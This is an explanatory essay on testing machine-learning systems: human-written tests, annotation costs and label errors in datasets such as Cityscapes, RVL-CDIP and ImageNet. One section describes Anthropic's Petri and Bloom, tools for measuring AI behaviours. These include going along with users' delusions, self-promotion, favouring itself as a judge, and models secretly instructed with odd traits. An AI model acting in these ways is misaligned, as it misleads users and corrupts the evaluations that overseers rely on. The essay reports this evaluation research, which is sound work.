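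Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to find sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. Working alone, this person combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all of them about relatives and jobs ("My mom is a doctor"), and found 4 errors. With AdaTest's suggestions, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This is a single case, but the listed subjects show how narrow the person's unaided tests were.

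Testers' own social position also limits what they can imagine. Of the 24 people who tested the content filter, half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote comments from both points of view. Other people who held the point of view a comment was meant to express then judged whether they could imagine posting it themselves. They said yes twice as often when the tester shared their views as when the tester was playing a role.

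Templates narrow the tests further because sentences from one template share a grammar, so a network that handles one will probably handle most of the others. CheckList tested Microsoft's classifier on clear praise and negated praise, and measured failure rates of 4% and 0%. AdaTest's users later found many failures of the same service on the same topics. Some involved changes that CheckList's templates had no slot for, such as verb tense. For example, the service classified "I really liked this place" correctly but classified "I really like this place" as neutral.

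Writers have habits even when they don't use templates. Nie and colleagues kept all statements by some workers out of the training data. Before training on the adversarial examples, RoBERTa scored 31.4% on these workers' statements and 31.1% on the whole test set, so their statements were no harder than the rest. After training, it scored 49.7% on them and 53.7% on the whole set. BERT shows the same pattern. The models had therefore partly learned how particular people write.

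The evidence that people adapt to the model they are testing is weaker than it looks. On the first-round test set, BERT scores 0% and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scores 47.6%. But BERT scores zero because the researchers kept only statements it got wrong, and it would have done so even if the writers had ignored its behaviour. In later rounds, the researchers switched at random between several trained copies of RoBERTa so that writers could not exploit the quirks of one. BERT, which had played no part in those rounds, scored about 29% on both test sets, below the 33% expected from guessing, so most of these failures can't have been peculiar to the model the writers were facing. The topics people found with AdaVision while testing ViT-H/14 also caused failures in an older network, ResNet-50. On new images from those topics, ViT-H/14 failed on 28% and ResNet-50 on 57%.

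### Failures that no metric was looking for

People who read a model's outputs can notice problems that nobody set out to measure. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, one practitioner noticed that a question-answering bot sometimes repeated the question as its answer, which none of the study's scores measured. The practitioner opened a new topic for the problem and looked for more examples. In an earlier session, an expert found that a classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. She guessed that sentences with a cheerful first half might mislead it in general, which further tests could confirm or refute.

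People can also notice that the task itself is unclear. One participant gave the bot two false products, 18 for 2 times 8 and 27 for 3 times 8, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic, but the question seems to ask for the next number in a false pattern. The participant marked the result "not sure", whereas a program restricted to pass and fail would have had to choose one.

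Gao and colleagues compared topics that people found using AdaVision with captions produced by Domino, an automatic method that groups a network's errors on an existing test set and describes each group. If a caption describes a real weakness, new pictures that match it should also produce many errors. For ViT-H/14, the failure rate on new pictures was 28.5% for the AdaVision topics and 8.6% or 7.3% for Domino's captions, depending on the version. These averages exclude Domino's unusable captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the captions in one version and 33% in the other.

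The comparison somewhat favours people, who could search billions of images, whereas Domino had only the network's few errors on ImageNet, a standard image collection. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six object classes. But people had another advantage, which doesn't depend on the size of the collection. They could look at new pictures, see that a description was wrong and change it. Domino's caption about a woman sitting on a chair with a broom described its group well enough, but the network failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

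Several testers may notice more than one tester would. The six practitioners created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. However, they were working on two different tasks, so some of that variety is unsurprising.

### Tests that language models write

Language models can now carry out most of the steps that CheckList left to people. Anthropic has released two tools for testing how models behave in conversation. With Petri, a person supplies instructions for a scenario, and an auditing model explores the target model's behaviour broadly and may find something unexpected. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) measures how often a model shows a behaviour specified in advance. One model interprets the description of the behaviour, a second invents scenarios, a third simulates the user and any software tools, and a fourth scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The same model can fill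 all four roles.

The person still has to define the behaviour and choose the type of interaction, and can also provide example conversations. They then read a sample of the generated tests and revise the instructions until the tests capture what they meant. Gupta and colleagues describe this as the most hands-on phase. In a few days, they produced tests of four behaviours, such as going along with a user's delusions, and ran them on 16 models.

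To validate the scores, the researchers rated 40 conversations by hand and compared their ratings with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations in the same order as the researchers. It agreed with them best on very low and very high scores. The figure may somewhat overstate Opus's agreement, because the researchers had refined the scoring instructions by studying its mistakes. There were also only three or four conversations for each of the 12 behaviours.

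In another check, the researchers secretly instructed models to show one of ten odd traits and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It could for every trait except self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom with a human-designed test from Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test measures whether a model acting as a neutral judge favours itself. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order, but it had received four example conversations modelled on the original test. The result therefore shows that Bloom can reproduce a human design, not that it would have come up with one. Without examples, Opus 4.1 produced a different but also valid kind of scenario. The ranking also shifted with the amount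 of reasoning the evaluating model was allowed, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration.

Bloom's measure of variety is less convincing. The user can ask for 50 separate scenarios, or for ten with four variations of each, and a model then rates how diverse the set is. The ratings closely tracked this setting, which shows that the rating model can recognise repetition. But the experiment did not compare the scenarios with human-written ones or establish how many ways of showing the behaviour the scenarios missed.

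Models also tend to produce certain kinds of test inputs. When the researchers had different models write 100 political questions each, GPT-5 produced mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A tester who relies on one model for scenarios may therefore replace one person's blind spots with others that are harder to notice, especially if thousands of tests share them.

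Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where correctness is objective, such as when deciding whether code works, because the judging model may not be capable enough. Automated verdicts on coding agents still need checking. *ABTest* (Dai, 2026) ran 647 test cases on several configurations of three families of these agents and flagged 1,573 anomalies, of which people confirmed 642 (about 41%) as new and genuine.

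## Writing the expected outputs: time and money

A template can generate a thousand sentences that share one expected output, but photographs, scans and recordings usually each need their own. The time it takes to write each output depends on how detailed it must be and how much the writer has to know.

### From a class name to an outline

In *What's the Point* (2015), Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues compared ways of labelling PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object, such as birds, cars and sheep. They timed online workers who marked objects with points or squiggles, and took the times for the other methods from earlier studies.

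A worker needs about a second to decide whether a class is present, so checking all 20 classes takes 20 seconds. An average image shows 1.5 of the classes and 2.8 separate objects. Ruling out the absent classes takes 18.5 seconds, and clicking on one object of each class present takes 2.4 seconds per class, for a total of 18.5 + 1.5 × 2.4 = 22.1 seconds. A careful outline takes 79 seconds per object, which brings the total to 18.5 + 2.8 × 79 = 239.7 seconds. Bearman and colleagues also put the time to draw a box around an object at 10.2 seconds, which gives about 47 seconds per image.

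| Answer | Seconds per image | Errors it can reveal in a network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 20.0 | Objects missed or invented |
| One point per class | 22.1 | Also some objects found in the wrong place |
| One squiggle per class | 34.9 | Also some objects found only in part |
| A box around every object | about 47 | Also wrong counts, positions and sizes |
| An outline of every object | 239.7 | Also wrong shapes |

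Street scenes contain far more objects. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. In 5,000 of them, annotators assigned almost every pixel to one of 30 classes, such as road, person or car. They also marked each person and vehicle separately, and an average image contains seven people and twelve vehicles. Annotation and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per image, or more than 7,500 hours for all 5,000.

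### Fog, darkness and second looks

The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. By contrast, 2,000 of the 2,500 Swiss street images in *MUSES*, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), were taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

The annotators first labelled each photograph on its own and marked whatever they couldn't make out as unknown. They then revised the labels using an enhanced version of the image, neighbouring frames, data from other sensors and a recording of the same place in clear daylight. In both stages, a different annotator checked the labels for mistakes and refined them. The figures in the table are totals for both stages.

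| Difficulty | Scenes | Drawing | Quality control | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 728 | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 3 h |
| Medium | 1,345 | 3 h | 2 h 40 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Hard | 265 | 4 h | 3 h 20 min | 7 h 20 min |
| Very hard | 9 | 4 h 50 min | 3 h 50 min | 8 h 40 min |

The work took 11,827 hours, or about six and a half years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Quality control took about 5,600 hours, or 47% of the total, so a budget for drawing alone would cover little more than half of what is needed. Brödermann and colleagues give an average of 4.6 hours per image, but the average is about five hours for the 2,347 scenes in the breakdown, which doesn't cover the rest.

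The second stage changed the test results considerably. A network that used only the camera image scored 58.0 out of 100 against the first-stage labels and 46.9 against the final ones, which also covered dark or blurred regions that annotators had left blank. The score, panoptic quality, measures how well a network finds, classifies and outlines what is in the scene. Cheap labels can therefore make a network look better than it is, because annotators skip the places where it is most likely to be wrong.

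It is debatable whether all the additional errors are failures. By a strict definition, some of those regions are not valid inputs for a network that receives only the photograph, because nobody could have identified them from it, but a car still has to avoid whatever is in them.

### Two budgets

To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs on one in 10,000 images, a tester needs 30,000 random images. Labeling them at 1.5 hours each takes 45,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people.

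The cost of those hours depends on where the workers are. Label Your Data, a labelling company, typically charges 6 dollars per hour, so the job would cost 270,000 dollars. *How Much Do Image Annotation Services Cost?* (Admon W.) compares more than 30 providers and quotes 24.84 and 28.80 dollars per hour for workers in the United States. At those rates, the same job would cost 1.1 to 1.3 million dollars. The comparison comes from BasicAI, which sells labelling itself, so the figures are only a rough guide.

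Other providers charge by the piece. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a Hyundai network that divides road images into lanes, markings, vehicles and other classes. Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, so the study illustrates them with Google's public prices at the time. Google counted each segment labelled by one worker as a unit. It charged 0.87 dollars for each of the first 50,000 units in a month and 0.85 dollars for each of the next 950,000. The cost of 10,000 frames follows in four steps:

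1. A frame typically has five to ten segments. If three people label each one, a frame uses 15 to 30 units.
2. The 10,000 frames use 150,000 to 300,000 units.
3. The first 50,000 units cost 43,500 dollars, and the other 100,000 to 250,000 cost 85,000 to 212,500 dollars.
4. The total is 128,500 to 256,000 dollars, or about 13 to 26 dollars per frame.

At 24 frames per second, that pays for labels on seven minutes of video.

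These prices are out of date. According to Admon W., providers now often charge 0.20 to 3 dollars per segmented image, so 10,000 frames would cost 2,000 to 30,000 dollars. But the old and new prices may not cover the same work, because the old one includes paying three people for every segment and the new range includes much simpler pictures. At 6 dollars per hour, 3 dollars buys 30 minutes, a third of the time a Cityscapes image took.

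Starting prices raise the same doubt. AnnotationBox's *Data Annotation Pricing* lists 0.04 dollars for a box and 0.06 dollars for a polygon. The polygon price is only 50% higher, but a careful outline takes nearly eight times as long to draw as a box, in the figures Bearman and colleagues use. A six-cent polygon is probably a rough shape with few corners, or a program may draw it first and a person then corrects it. Admon W. warns that a program's poor suggestions can add correction work and bias the person who checks them.

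For years, buyers could also use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where Bearman and colleagues had collected their points. *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a page from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists the permitted payments to workers. The minimum was 1.2 cents for classifying an image, 3.6 cents for drawing boxes and 84 cents for labelling pixels. The maximum for pixels was 1.20 dollars, so someone who spent an hour and a half on a street scene would have earned at most 80 cents an hour, too little for buyers to expect Cityscapes quality.

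That market closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Buyers already had reason to doubt that the answers they paid for came from humans. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete tasks.

### Answers that need an expert or an experiment

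A short answer can take more time and money to produce than a detailed one. In Pei and colleagues' example, a security professional may have to run a program in a sandbox before giving the one-word answer "malicious". A doctor reading a scan may be able to say only that a shadow looks suspicious, and doctors then need a tissue sample to find out whether it is cancer. Asking three more doctors to look at the same scan doesn't replace the sample. Relying on tissue samples also limits the choice of inputs. Doctors take them mainly from patients who already worry them, so the scans with the most reliable answers are not a random selection.

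Sometimes an expert only needs to check outlines that someone else has drawn. Admon W. puts high-precision medical or scientific segmentation at 2 to 8 dollars per image, and the most expensive labour in the comparison at 60 dollars per hour. At that rate, 8 dollars pays for eight minutes of work, which may be enough for a specialist to review the outlines in an image but is hardly enough to draw intricate ones from scratch.

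Research-level questions for language models are an extreme case. A program can instantly compare the model's answer with the expected output, which may be just one number. But the question's author has to work out that number, and should choose a problem with no published solution, since a model might otherwise reproduce that solution. Another specialist in the same narrow field then has to check the author's answer.

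If one specialist spends ten hours writing and solving a question, another spends five hours checking it, and both are paid 60 dollars per hour, the question costs 900 dollars. A set of 300 would cost 270,000 dollars, as much as labelling 30,000 street images at 1.5 hours each and 6 dollars per hour. The specialists' hours are assumed, but the example shows how expert time can make a small test set as expensive as a large one. Even if a model answered all 300 questions correctly, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails on at most 1% of such questions.

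### Cheaper labels and what they lose

People can also label less precisely. The Cityscapes annotators spent under seven minutes on each of 20,000 further images, less than a thirteenth of the time they spent on each finely labelled image. They drew rough polygons that had to stay inside a single class but did not have to reach the object's edge. These coarse labels cover 67.5% of the pixels, compared with 97.1% for the fine ones.

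Coarse labels are accurate for the pixels they cover. Annotators also labelled the 5,000 finely annotated images coarsely, and 97% of the coarsely labelled pixels had the same class as in the fine version. For comparison, when two people finely labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of all pixels, or 98% excluding areas that either had marked as unclear. The coarse labels mainly lack the edges of objects. A test based on them could confirm that a network recognises the pavement, but might not reveal that it misplaces the kerb.

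Marking an object with a single point takes even less time but doesn't record its shape. Workers who pointed at one object per class hit a pixel of a different class 7.2% of the time. When they had to mark every object, 14.8% of their clicks were on the wrong class and they missed 7.9% of the objects. Some of the clicks counted as wrong were on small or blurred objects missing from the official labels.

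Both teams used their cheap labels for training and kept detailed ones for testing. A training algorithm can average out gaps and errors in the labels over thousands of examples. But in a test, a gap in the labels hides a failure, and an error can make a correct output look wrong.

Another way to save time is to label a scene once and reuse the labels in many pictures of it. Liao, Xie and Geiger (2021), in *KITTI-360*, drove a car with cameras and laser scanners through 73.7 kilometres of suburbs. The scanners recorded the surroundings as a cloud of points in three dimensions. Annotators enclosed each object in the cloud in a simple solid, such as a box, and named it. For a moving car, they set the size of the box once and its position at a few moments, and the labelling tool filled in the rest of the path. A program then projected the labels into every camera frame.

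A stretch of about 200 metres took three hours to label and appeared in about 240 frames, so labelling took about 0.75 minutes per frame. All 379 stretches therefore took about 1,140 hours and produced labels for more than 150,000 images. The MUSES annotators needed ten times as long to label 2,500 images.

A box around a tree also contains a lot of sky, so the program must identify which pixels belong to the tree. It does this partly with a neural network trained on Cityscapes images. Anyone who tests another network against these labels is therefore partly comparing two networks, and may miss errors they share.

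Liao and colleagues checked the transferred labels against 240 frames labelled by hand. The labels were correct for 93.1% of pixels in static parts of the scene and 94.1% for moving objects. Large surfaces such as roads count for more in these percentages because they cover more pixels. On a stricter measure, which averages the overlap between transferred and hand-drawn regions equally across classes, the labels scored 81.2% for static parts and only 63.5% for moving objects. Errors tended to occur at distant buildings, fences and the edges of trees.

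The program also estimates a confidence for each pixel's label. If it labels only the 70% of static pixels with the highest confidence, its accuracy rises to 98.4%. KITTI-360 therefore gives low-confidence pixels less weight when scoring a network. This reduces the effect of wrong labels on the score, but it also makes the test more lenient in places that are hard to recognise.

The low cost per frame is also misleading, because the 240 frames show the same 200 metres of road and are worth far less as test cases than 240 independent images. The method also needs three-dimensional data, from a laser scanner or several overlapping camera views, so it can't label a single picture from the web.

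### When labelling is prohibitively expensive

Pei and colleagues called the human effort of labelling prohibitive. For 30,000 images, that depends almost entirely on the answer required.

| Answer | Time per image | Hours for 30,000 images | Cost at 6 dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one given class is present | 1 second | 8 | 50 dollars |
| Which of 20 classes are present | 20 seconds | 167 | 1,000 dollars |
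| Coarse street labels | 7 minutes | 3,500 | 21,000 dollars |
| Fine street labels | 1.5 hours | 45,000 | 270,000 dollars |
| Fine labels, mostly in bad conditions | 4.6 hours | 138,000 | 828,000 dollars |

One person can assign classes to a set of ordinary photographs in a month, so the complaint about time and money is exaggerated for such images. Most university groups can't produce detailed labels for street scenes, but a carmaker may be able to. The larger of the two Hyundai data collections contains 60,532 training images and 10,000 test images, all labelled by hand.

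A team can also reuse its labels for every network it tests, which reduces the time and money spent per network. The 1,525 Cityscapes test images took about 2,300 hours to label, and researchers can use them for as long as the task stays the same. But tasks do change. For example, the second Hyundai collection has separate classes for vehicle wheels and roadside structures, which the first lacks, so a team can't use the older labels to test whether a network recognises them.

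High labelling costs also keep test sets small. A failure that affects one image in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing among 1,525 independent images. Cordts and colleagues also left out the rarest classes and scored 19 of the 30.

Testing for very rare failures can exceed even a generous budget. To support a claim that a network fails on at most one image in a million, a tester needs three million images without a failure. Naming the classes in them would take almost 17,000 hours and cost 100,000 dollars at the same rate, which a large company could afford. Fine street labels would take 4.5 million hours and cost 27 million dollars.

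Asking a narrower question is often the best way to save money. To find out whether a network fails to detect horses, someone only has to mark which of the 30,000 images contain one, which takes about eight hours. But those labels won't show that the network also misclassifies puddles as holes in the road. Detailed labels can reveal errors that nobody was looking for, provided the labels are right. Checking them can be a major project. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents.

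## Checking the expected outputs: how often the answer key is wrong

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, invoice or resume. Most researchers who build document classifiers test them on this collection, and the best reported network matches 98.8% of the labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, almost nine times the network's reported error rate of 1.2%.

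A wrong label can make a test fail when the network's output is correct (a false alarm) or pass when the output is wrong but matches the label (a miss). Which is more common depends on whether the network makes the same mistakes as the people who supplied the labels.

### How an audit works

In an audit, people who didn't write the labels look at the inputs again. They need written definitions of the classes and a rule for cases they can't decide. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. They reviewed 1,000 pages from each category, noted what they found and settled the borderline cases. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so the definitions assign them to budget.

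Seven student volunteers then received batches of 1,000 pages from a single category, with its definition, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead reviewed every "no", every "unsure" and some of the "yes" answers, and the team revised the definitions when new borderline cases came up. About 1% of the pages remained doubtful and count as neither errors nor correct. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

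ImageNet needed a more elaborate procedure because it has 1,000 classes. Researchers mostly test on its 50,000 validation images. The original crowd workers saw an image and a proposed label, typically the search term that had found the image, and only had to confirm it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled all 50,000 images from scratch and called the result ReImageNet:

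1. They trained seven annotators and divided the classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep 1,000 classes in mind.
2. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a definition that matched them. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, officially means the spike of a grain plant, but most of its images show corn.
3. The annotator drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and named its class. Other networks suggested boxes and classes, which the annotator could ignore.
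4. Annotators who were in doubt pressed a "Not sure" button and could list candidate classes. They used a different button if the image contained none of the 1,000 classes.
5. The team gave some images to several annotators without telling them, and compared the results. It is now going through the images a second time.

The rule in the third step changed during the project. At first, annotators had to label every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and people could recognise them only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked.

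The new labels can be wrong too. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the networks' suggestions may have influenced them. In an earlier study, they reviewed difficult images on which the AI model GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and in about half the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own. Some corrections also took research. A snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks almost identical. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

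### What the auditors found

| ImageNet validation images | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class present, and the original label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes present, and the label names one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class present, but the label names another | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes present, but the label names none of them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None of the 1,000 classes present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

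The last three rows are the label errors, which add up to about 12%. In RVL-CDIP, the errors also fall into three groups. For 3.8% of the pages a different category is correct, for 5.2% no category fits, and for 1.5% the label is only one of several that fit.

These are averages, and error rates vary widely between categories. In RVL-CDIP, 31.3% of the letter labels are wrong, but only 1.5% of the resume labels. Of the pages that Larson and Leach moved out of the letter category, they relabeled 84% as memos. They describe the boundary between the two as often unclear and had to set their own rule for it, so part of the 31.3% depends on that rule.

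A team can estimate its overall label error rate by checking a sample. The error rate was 9.8% in a review of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages and 10.5% in a later review of all 320,000. But a sample doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong, so the team can't use it to correct the verdicts on individual outputs compared with those labels.

### Wrong outputs that pass

The RVL-CDIP test set has 40,000 pages, and 4,317 of them have a label error. A network with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with 480 labels. Even if all 480 were erroneous, the network would still agree with the other 3,837 erroneous labels, or 89% of them.

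Only some of these 4,317 pages have a wrong output that passes. On 2,511 of them, no category is correct, so the network can't give a right answer. On 640, the label is one of several right answers. On the other 1,166, the auditors found a better label, and on at least 686 of those the network must have given the wrong answer and passed.

Larson and Leach tested LayoutLMv3, a network that uses a page's text, layout and image, on those 1,166 pages. It repeated the answer key's wrong label 75.8% of the time and gave the corrected label 15.7% of the time. About 884 wrong outputs therefore passed, and about 183 correct ones counted as failures.

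Such agreement is possible because the network learned from training labels with the same errors. Some errors follow a pattern unrelated to the content. Several hundred pages in the collection contain only the text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of them are labeled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such test pages, which counts as correct for 43 of the pages.

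Most pages carry an identification code from the court proceedings, which indicates where the page was stored in the archive. A classifier given only information about these codes got 69% of the labels right. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image classifiers lost 12 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on pages that had no single clear label, but only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The networks had been using the codes largely to reproduce labels that the content didn't support.

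The original test set showed little of the harm that the wrong labels had done. LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% on it, but only 83.7% on 1,002 documents from other sources. After training on corrected labels, it scored 97.2% on those documents. Almost all of the improvement was on handwritten pages. Its accuracy there had been between 16% and 31%, depending on the training run, and rose to 93%.

### Right outputs that fail

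The opposite problem arises when a network doesn't share the errors in the labels. Suppose it gives a wrong answer on 2% of 10,000 inputs, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent:

- On 8,820 inputs, both the network and the label are right.
- On 980 inputs, the network is right and the label is wrong. These are false alarms.
- On 180 inputs, the network is wrong and the label is right. These are real failures.
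- On 20 inputs, both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, the output passes.

If all 20 pass, the test reports 1,160 failures, of which 980, or about 84%, are false alarms. The network scores 88.4%, although its true accuracy is 98%. If developers then halve its error rate to 1%, false alarms make up 92% of the reported failures. As the network improves, testers spend a larger share of their time investigating correct outputs.

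However, a network's errors are often not independent of the label errors. If they were independent for RVL-CDIP, even a perfect network would score only about 89.5%, far below the reported 98.8%. One reason is that the training and test labels share errors, and another is that an input that confuses people may also confuse networks.

If a network's errors were independent of errors in the original labels, it would be equally accurate whether the original label was right or wrong. Volkov and colleagues scored networks against the new ImageNet labels on images with a single class. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model, was right on 80.9% of the images with a correct original label but only 46.1% of those with a wrong one. For EVA-02, a specialised classifier trained on ImageNet, the figures were 96.9% and 35.6%. EVA-02 may have learned some of the wrong labels, but the gap for GPT-5.4 suggests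 that many of the mislabelled images are also difficult.

Wrong labels can distort comparisons between networks. On all images that contain at least one of the classes, GPT-5.4's score rises from 72.5% with the original labels to 77.6% with the new ones, while EVA-02's stays at about 91.3%. Part of the increase comes from a more lenient scoring rule that accepts any labelled object in the image as an answer, but the same rule applied to EVA-02.

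Checking only the labels of apparent failures saves time, and it would work well in the calculation above, where looking at 1,160 inputs would clear up all 980 false alarms. With LayoutLMv3, however, it would reveal fewer than a quarter of the 1,166 labels that need correcting, because the network's outputs match most of the others. It also biases the score upward, because it removes false alarms but leaves the misses in place.

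### Errors and ambiguous inputs

A label can be correct and still be a poor expected output. One ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" does show a mouse, but the new annotation lists eight classes, including a desk, a mobile phone and a window shade. Under the original label, a network that answers "desk" wrongly fails. If the test accepts all eight classes, that network passes, but so does one that answers "window shade", even if it recognised nothing on the desk.

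Volkov and colleagues also offer a stricter test. They cut out each object with as much of its surroundings as possible without including any other labelled object, which produces 38,628 pictures. They had to leave out objects whose boxes overlapped with others.

Even careful people can disagree about whether a label is wrong. In ReaL (2020), an earlier relabelling of the same 50,000 images, people accepted or rejected classes that several networks had proposed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL with ReImageNet on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet gives a definite answer. Of the original labels, 3,008 are wrong according to both, another 2,402 according to ReImageNet alone, and another 4,448 according to ReaL alone.

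The two relabelings therefore agree on 86% of the images. Because most labels are right, they would agree on 77% even if each had rejected the same number of labels as it did but picked them at random. Both reject only 31% of the labels that at least one of them rejects. ImageNet's error rate is about 6% if a label counts as wrong only when both reject it, and about 20% if one rejection is enough.

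Part of the disagreement comes from the different questions the annotators answered. ReaL's raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images, though a class that no network had proposed might have been correct. Some images have no single answer that competent people would confidently give, so those images are not valid inputs for a test with one label per image. More annotators can reveal such cases, but a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

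### Using a network to find label errors

Because reviewing every label takes so long, several methods use a network to find the suspicious ones. The best known, confident learning, works roughly as follows:

1. Train a network on the existing labels. Then have it estimate the probability of each class for inputs it did not see in training.
2. For each class, take all the inputs with that label and average the probabilities that the network gives to the class. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
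3. Flag an input if the probability of some class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold.

Suppose the network gives pages labelled "memo" an average probability of 0.90 of being memos. If it gives a page labelled "letter" a 0.95 probability of being a memo, the method flags that page because 0.95 is above the 0.90 threshold. The threshold varies by class because networks are more confident about some classes than others.

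Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the RVL-CDIP test set with eleven networks. Counting unsure cases as errors, they found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong. Confident learning's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. It flagged only 22.8% of the errors with the best network for this purpose and 10.5% with the worst, LayoutLMv3, even though LayoutLMv3 classified pages more accurately than the other ten.

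The method assumes that label errors are rare enough for the network to learn the correct classes despite them. In RVL-CDIP, the errors are common and tend to be consistent. A network trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters will confidently label the next memo a letter too, so the error goes unnoticed. A better network may learn this mislabelling even more thoroughly.

Confident learning can still save work by finding some errors quickly. With LayoutLMv3, it flagged about 880 pages, of which about 500 had wrong or doubtful labels. Checking 880 random pages would have revealed about 100. However, a low count from this method doesn't show that the labels are good.

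### Why hard test sets collect wrong labels

When networks do too well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from inputs that existing networks get wrong, as Nie and colleagues did with their adversarial language tests. This method keeps difficult inputs, but it also keeps mislabeled ones, because a network that answers those correctly is marked wrong.

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's validation images, using ReImageNet to decide which labels are wrong. Across the whole set, 11.1% of the images have wrong labels, slightly below the 12% that Volkov and colleagues report, partly because Guo leaves out the 2% of images with an unsure annotation. Keeping only the images that one standard network, ResNet-50, fails on leaves about a quarter of the set, and 28% of those images have wrong labels. Keeping only the images that 66 networks all fail on leaves 1,892. ReImageNet gives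 a definite answer for 1,833 of them, and 61% have wrong labels.

The relation behind these figures is θ = πc/f, where

- π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set,
- c is the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive the screen,
- f is the share of all images that survive,
- θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors.

The formula divides the wrongly labelled survivors, πc, by all survivors, f. Of the 48,912 images with a definite answer, 5,410 have wrong labels, so π = 11.1%. The screen leaves 1,833 images, so f = 3.75%. About 1,118 of these survivors have wrong labels, so c = 1,118/5,410, or about 20.7%. This gives θ = 0.111 × 0.207/0.0375, or about 61%. Wrong labels are more common among the survivors because the screen removes more than 98% of the correctly labelled images but almost four fifths of the wrongly labelled ones.

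Only 11% of the remaining images show what the builder of a hard test set is looking for, which is a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 networks classified correctly. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

Guo also found that strict screens select much the same images as a simple detector of label errors. The detector picks the images whose labels get the lowest average probability from the 66 networks. When it picks as many images as the screen, 77% of its picks are also selected by the screen, and 58% have wrong labels. One researcher might therefore discard images as mislabelled while another publishes the same images as a hard test.

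### Replaying published screens

As a screen becomes stricter, the share of wrong labels among the surviving images rises fairly regularly, by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of images that survive halves. Guo fitted curves to screens built from the 66 networks and used the curves to predict the results of screens built from 36 other networks, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

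Guo then applied the rules of three published test sets to ImageNet's validation images:

| Test set whose rule Guo replayed | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four networks fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard: one network fails on 324 zoomed sections | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A: one network fails on ten sections, choosing among 200 classes | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |

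The predicted share of wrong labels for ImageNet-A is far too high. Guo traces the error to restricting the network to 200 classes. The network then can't confuse an object with one of the other 800 classes, so it fails on fewer images. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of these had wrong labels, within 4 percentage points of the prediction.

The restriction matters little for the labels because it makes the screen stricter without making it more selective for wrong labels. In this part of ImageNet, π is 6.5%. Going from all 1,000 classes to 200 lowers c from about 30% to about 8.5% and f from 6.9% to 2.3%. Both fall to about a third, so their ratio in the formula, and with it θ, barely changes.

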